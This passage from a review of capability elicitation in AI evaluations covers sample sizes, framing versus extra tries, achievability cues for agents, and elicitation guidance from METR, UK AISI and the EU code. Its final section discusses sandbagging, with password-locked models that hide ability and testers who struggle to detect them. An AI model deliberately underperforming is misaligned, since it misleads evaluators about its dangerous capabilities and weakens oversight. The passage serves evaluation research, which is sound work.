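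*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2% improvement takes nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent for an 80% chance of success, or 15 runs for a 95% chance. A result from those runs would hold for the tasks in that benchmark but might not hold for a new set of tasks.

Splitting the questions between tuning and reporting also leaves fewer for the final report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests putting 70–80% of them in the tuning set, as a rule of thumb. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions, which could reveal only effects of about 11 points or more, even with ten answers to each question. A tester choosing among seven prompts needs less tuning than one building a new agent, and could reserve at least half the questions for the final report.

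### Framing compared with other levers

For tasks with a definite answer, other changes usually raise a score more than framing does.

| Change | Model and test | Effect on the score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert role in the prompt | GPT-4.1, six of seven benchmarks | −1.2 to +2.4 |
| 10 million tokens per try instead of 1 million | Six models, 12 FrontierMath problems | +11.7 on average |
| 32 tries per problem instead of one | GPT-5, FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | +17 |
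| Detailed prompt and Lean tools | Claude Opus 4.8, FATE-X algebra problems | +10 |
| Automatic new rounds after a failed proof | Claude Opus 4.8, FATE-X, with the same prompt | +10 |

The tests differ too much for an exact ranking. The 17-point gain also depends on counting a problem as solved if any of the 32 answers is right, so a user would benefit only if they could recognise the right one. Epoch AI found that each doubling of tries helped less than the one before. Going from one try to two added 5.4 points, and going from 16 to 32 added 1.5.

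Extra tries can also substitute for a stronger model. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, the standard GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the problems in at least one of ten tries, the same share that GPT-5.4 Pro solved in Epoch AI's main test.

Worked examples help most when a model can't infer what the tester wants from the rest of the prompt. Current models often manage this without examples. In An and colleagues' algebra test, two examples made almost no difference to Gemini's accuracy, which was already close to the maximum.

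Examples can have a much larger effect when developers use them for fine-tuning. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that had been trained to score at least 10 points lower on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. Training these models on a single correct demonstration restored their full performance. The researchers had hidden an ability the models already had, so an ordinary model probably wouldn't gain as much.

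Framing may matter much more in long, open-ended tasks. In June 2026, a research group tested agents that had to discover a hidden judge's tastes. Each agent wrote instructions for a second model, which composed poems for the judge to score. Each score used part of a fixed budget, and the agent could stop at any time.

The researchers told some of the agents that the task was learnable, that an average of around 9 on the judge's scale was possible, and that a score of about 4 was far from the best. This tripled GPT-5.5's final result, from 0.13 to 0.41 on a normalised scale, and Claude Opus 4.6 also improved. In a related experiment that added advice on strategy, Claude used no more of the judge's scores than before but wrote about 1.3 times as many tokens, so the agents seem to have thought more about each result.

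This is the strongest evidence so far that telling a model a task is achievable can bring out more ability. The statement labels the task's difficulty, but it also gives the agent a target. An agent told that 9 is possible has a reason not to stop at 4. Nobody can honestly supply such a target for an unsolved problem. A prompt that gave the target without calling the task learnable would help separate the two effects.

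General demands for effort did not work as well. A long instruction to really try had no positive effect. When the harness answered every submission with a request to work harder, the agents in 13 of 15 runs eventually claimed to have run out of useful ideas, with more than half the budget unused on average. Handing the work to a fresh agent with a summary was more effective. If a persistence instruction produces no gain, testers should still try telling the model what is achievable and restarting with a fresh agent.

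### What elicitation guidance asks for

None of the main guidance on elicitation tells evaluators to vary statements about a model's ability or a task's difficulty. Several documents come close, and METR's (2024) guidelines come closest.

METR divides failures into three kinds. "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that works across tasks, while "real" ones have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have an easy fix on a particular task, but that fix might cause trouble on others. Evaluators should correct spurious failures even in the final test, either by repairing the fault and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. They should make an honest effort to fix real failures on practice tasks, then accept those that remain.

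METR's list of spurious failures includes several effects of low expectations. A model may wrongly claim that it can't do something, give up with plenty of tokens left, or assume that a task contains a mistake because it seems too hard. The list also includes failures that a few general facts in the prompt would fix, such as facts about what language models can do. Supplying those facts would be a form of expectation framing, although METR doesn't describe it that way or suggest testing its effect.

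METR describes these recommendations as reasoned guesses and had not tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as expected. For research problems, it also seems risky to count a run as a success because the model gave up. The model might have failed even if it had tried, so rerunning the task is safer.

METR's guidelines also include a realistic way to report a negative result. Evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, without having to claim that none exists. Another team can later check this by trying to find one.

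UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers experimental design in more detail. It asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, try every prompting technique that might help, and report negative results as well as positive ones. It mentions prompts that encourage strategic thinking or break a task into parts, but not prompts that make claims about the model's ability or the task's difficulty. It also cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

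The international network recommends recording each change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results, and advises evaluators to read failed transcripts for misunderstandings and subtle refusals. These practices would help evaluators notice that a model had stopped attempting a task, but the network doesn't list low expectations as a possible cause.

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to signatories that develop the most advanced models. The European Commission says they can rely on it to comply with their obligations under the AI Act. They must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, minimize the risk of underestimating a model, and match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse it. Examples of elicitation methods include more computing time, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

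The code's glossary suggests repeating an evaluation while varying parts of it, such as "the strength of prompts". That phrase is undefined and could cover more insistent prompts or better-written ones. A developer could cite it as a reason to test several framings, but the code doesn't require this. The code does call for enough staff and computing time to find refusals that artificially lower a score, and it gives at least 20 working days as an example of an appropriate length for an evaluation.

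Developers differ in how much they report about their own elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) checked eight developers' published safety evaluations against the code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported methods such as extra computing time, tools and prompt engineering. Anthropic also described revising prompts after analysing failures. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for the models it checked from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Its summary doesn't list expectation framing for any developer, though prompt engineering could include it.

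The comparison is from November 2025, and some reports have since become more detailed. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI plotted scores against reasoning effort instead of giving a single score. Developers could similarly report the range of scores across several framings.

Public demonstrations usually come with less information. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an internal model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that the evaluation was not properly controlled. It initially had confidence in a sixth proof but withdrew it, and believed at least five were probably correct. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch AI complains that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive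 mathematical results.

*About FrontierMath* (2026) says Epoch AI hopes to copy techniques from recent AI discoveries and publish the results, so outside testers may soon learn more about which methods matter. Epoch AI's standard test of open problems gives a model four runs of up to a million tokens each, with a Python tool, a command line and web search. Because these settings are fixed, Epoch AI could change only the prompt's wording and measure the difference.

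### Low expectations and deliberate underperformance

A model can also score below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model with low expectations, by contrast, gives up because it predicts failure. A different prompt may raise the score in either case, but the distinction matters because a sandbagging model could mislead evaluators about how dangerous it is.

One way to distinguish low expectations from sandbagging is to test what changes the score. Low expectations should depend on how hard a task appears, so disguising a famous conjecture should raise the score. Sandbagging should depend more on what the model's output implies about the consequences of doing well. Steele and Aronson's design, which varies only the stated purpose of the test, would help detect sandbagging.

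The pattern of errors can also help distinguish the effect of low expectations from sandbagging. Low expectations should lead mainly to short attempts and replies such as "I don't know", especially on tasks that look hard. Wrong answers to questions the model otherwise always gets right suggest deliberate mistakes, as they do with weak personas, but they point to sandbagging only if nothing in the prompt asked for mistakes.

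The model's own forecasts are weaker evidence, because a model that hides its ability could also give a false forecast. A model that predicts failure, makes little effort and improves when told that the task is solvable may have tried less because it expected to fail. To rule out deliberate hiding, the tester would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's statements, such as measurements of its activations.

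Taylor and colleagues found that even skilled testers had trouble telling which models were underperforming on purpose. One team prepared five models, two of which did so, and another team tried to identify those two. Using prompts, transcripts and probes, the testers classified only one of the five correctly. They classified two correctly when they could also train the models.

Training on a correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too. A higher score after training therefore shows that the earlier score was too low, but not why. The result may also overstate how well training works, because Taylor and colleagues built the sandbagging into their models directly. A model that had learned to hide its abilities for its own reasons might be harder to restore to full performance.
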